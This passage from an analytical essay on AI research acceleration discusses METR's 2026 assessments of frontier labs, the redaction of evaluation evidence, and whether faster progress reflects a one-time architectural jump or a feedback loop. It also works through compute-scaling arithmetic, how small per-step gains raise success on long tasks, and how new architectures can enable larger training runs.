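Outsiders may learn little about the stages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would include information about a breakthrough architecture.

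Even people who know that progress has sped up may be unable to tell why. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. According to Globaia, commentators have noted that a single jump would fit these data just as well as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for the following year, because after a single jump progress might continue at its new pace.

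METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the group examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, along with private information about how the companies used them. Evaluators with such access could see a new design improve through its test stages and begin safety work before its release. A government that relied only on public models would not get this warning, even if the lab had moved slowly.

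### Why the same compute gain can have different effects

Capabilities don't rise in proportion to compute. At modern Transformers' exponent of 0.093, a tenfold gain removes 19% of the loss above the floor, and a 49-fold gain removes 30%. So a delay that made the gain almost five times as large would increase the fall in loss by little more than half.

The effect on users depends on the task. A model that already answers 95% of an exam's questions correctly can gain at most five percentage points, whatever the size of the breakthrough. On long tasks, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in 13% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 37%.

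Some valuable designs save almost no compute at a fixed size. Patel and Han argue that research on model design has contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, by preventing unstable training or memory shortages. Such a design might look almost worthless at today's scale and still allow a much larger model next year. In that case, the jump would come with the larger run, and its size would depend on how much compute the lab could add.

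The gain may also be undefined. Gundlach and colleagues note that this happens if the old design's performance levels off, because no amount of compute will then let it match the new one. A new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects could have this effect if it could learn things that language models can't learn at any size. The gain then couldn't be converted into years either, because ordinary progress with the old design would never reach the same ability.
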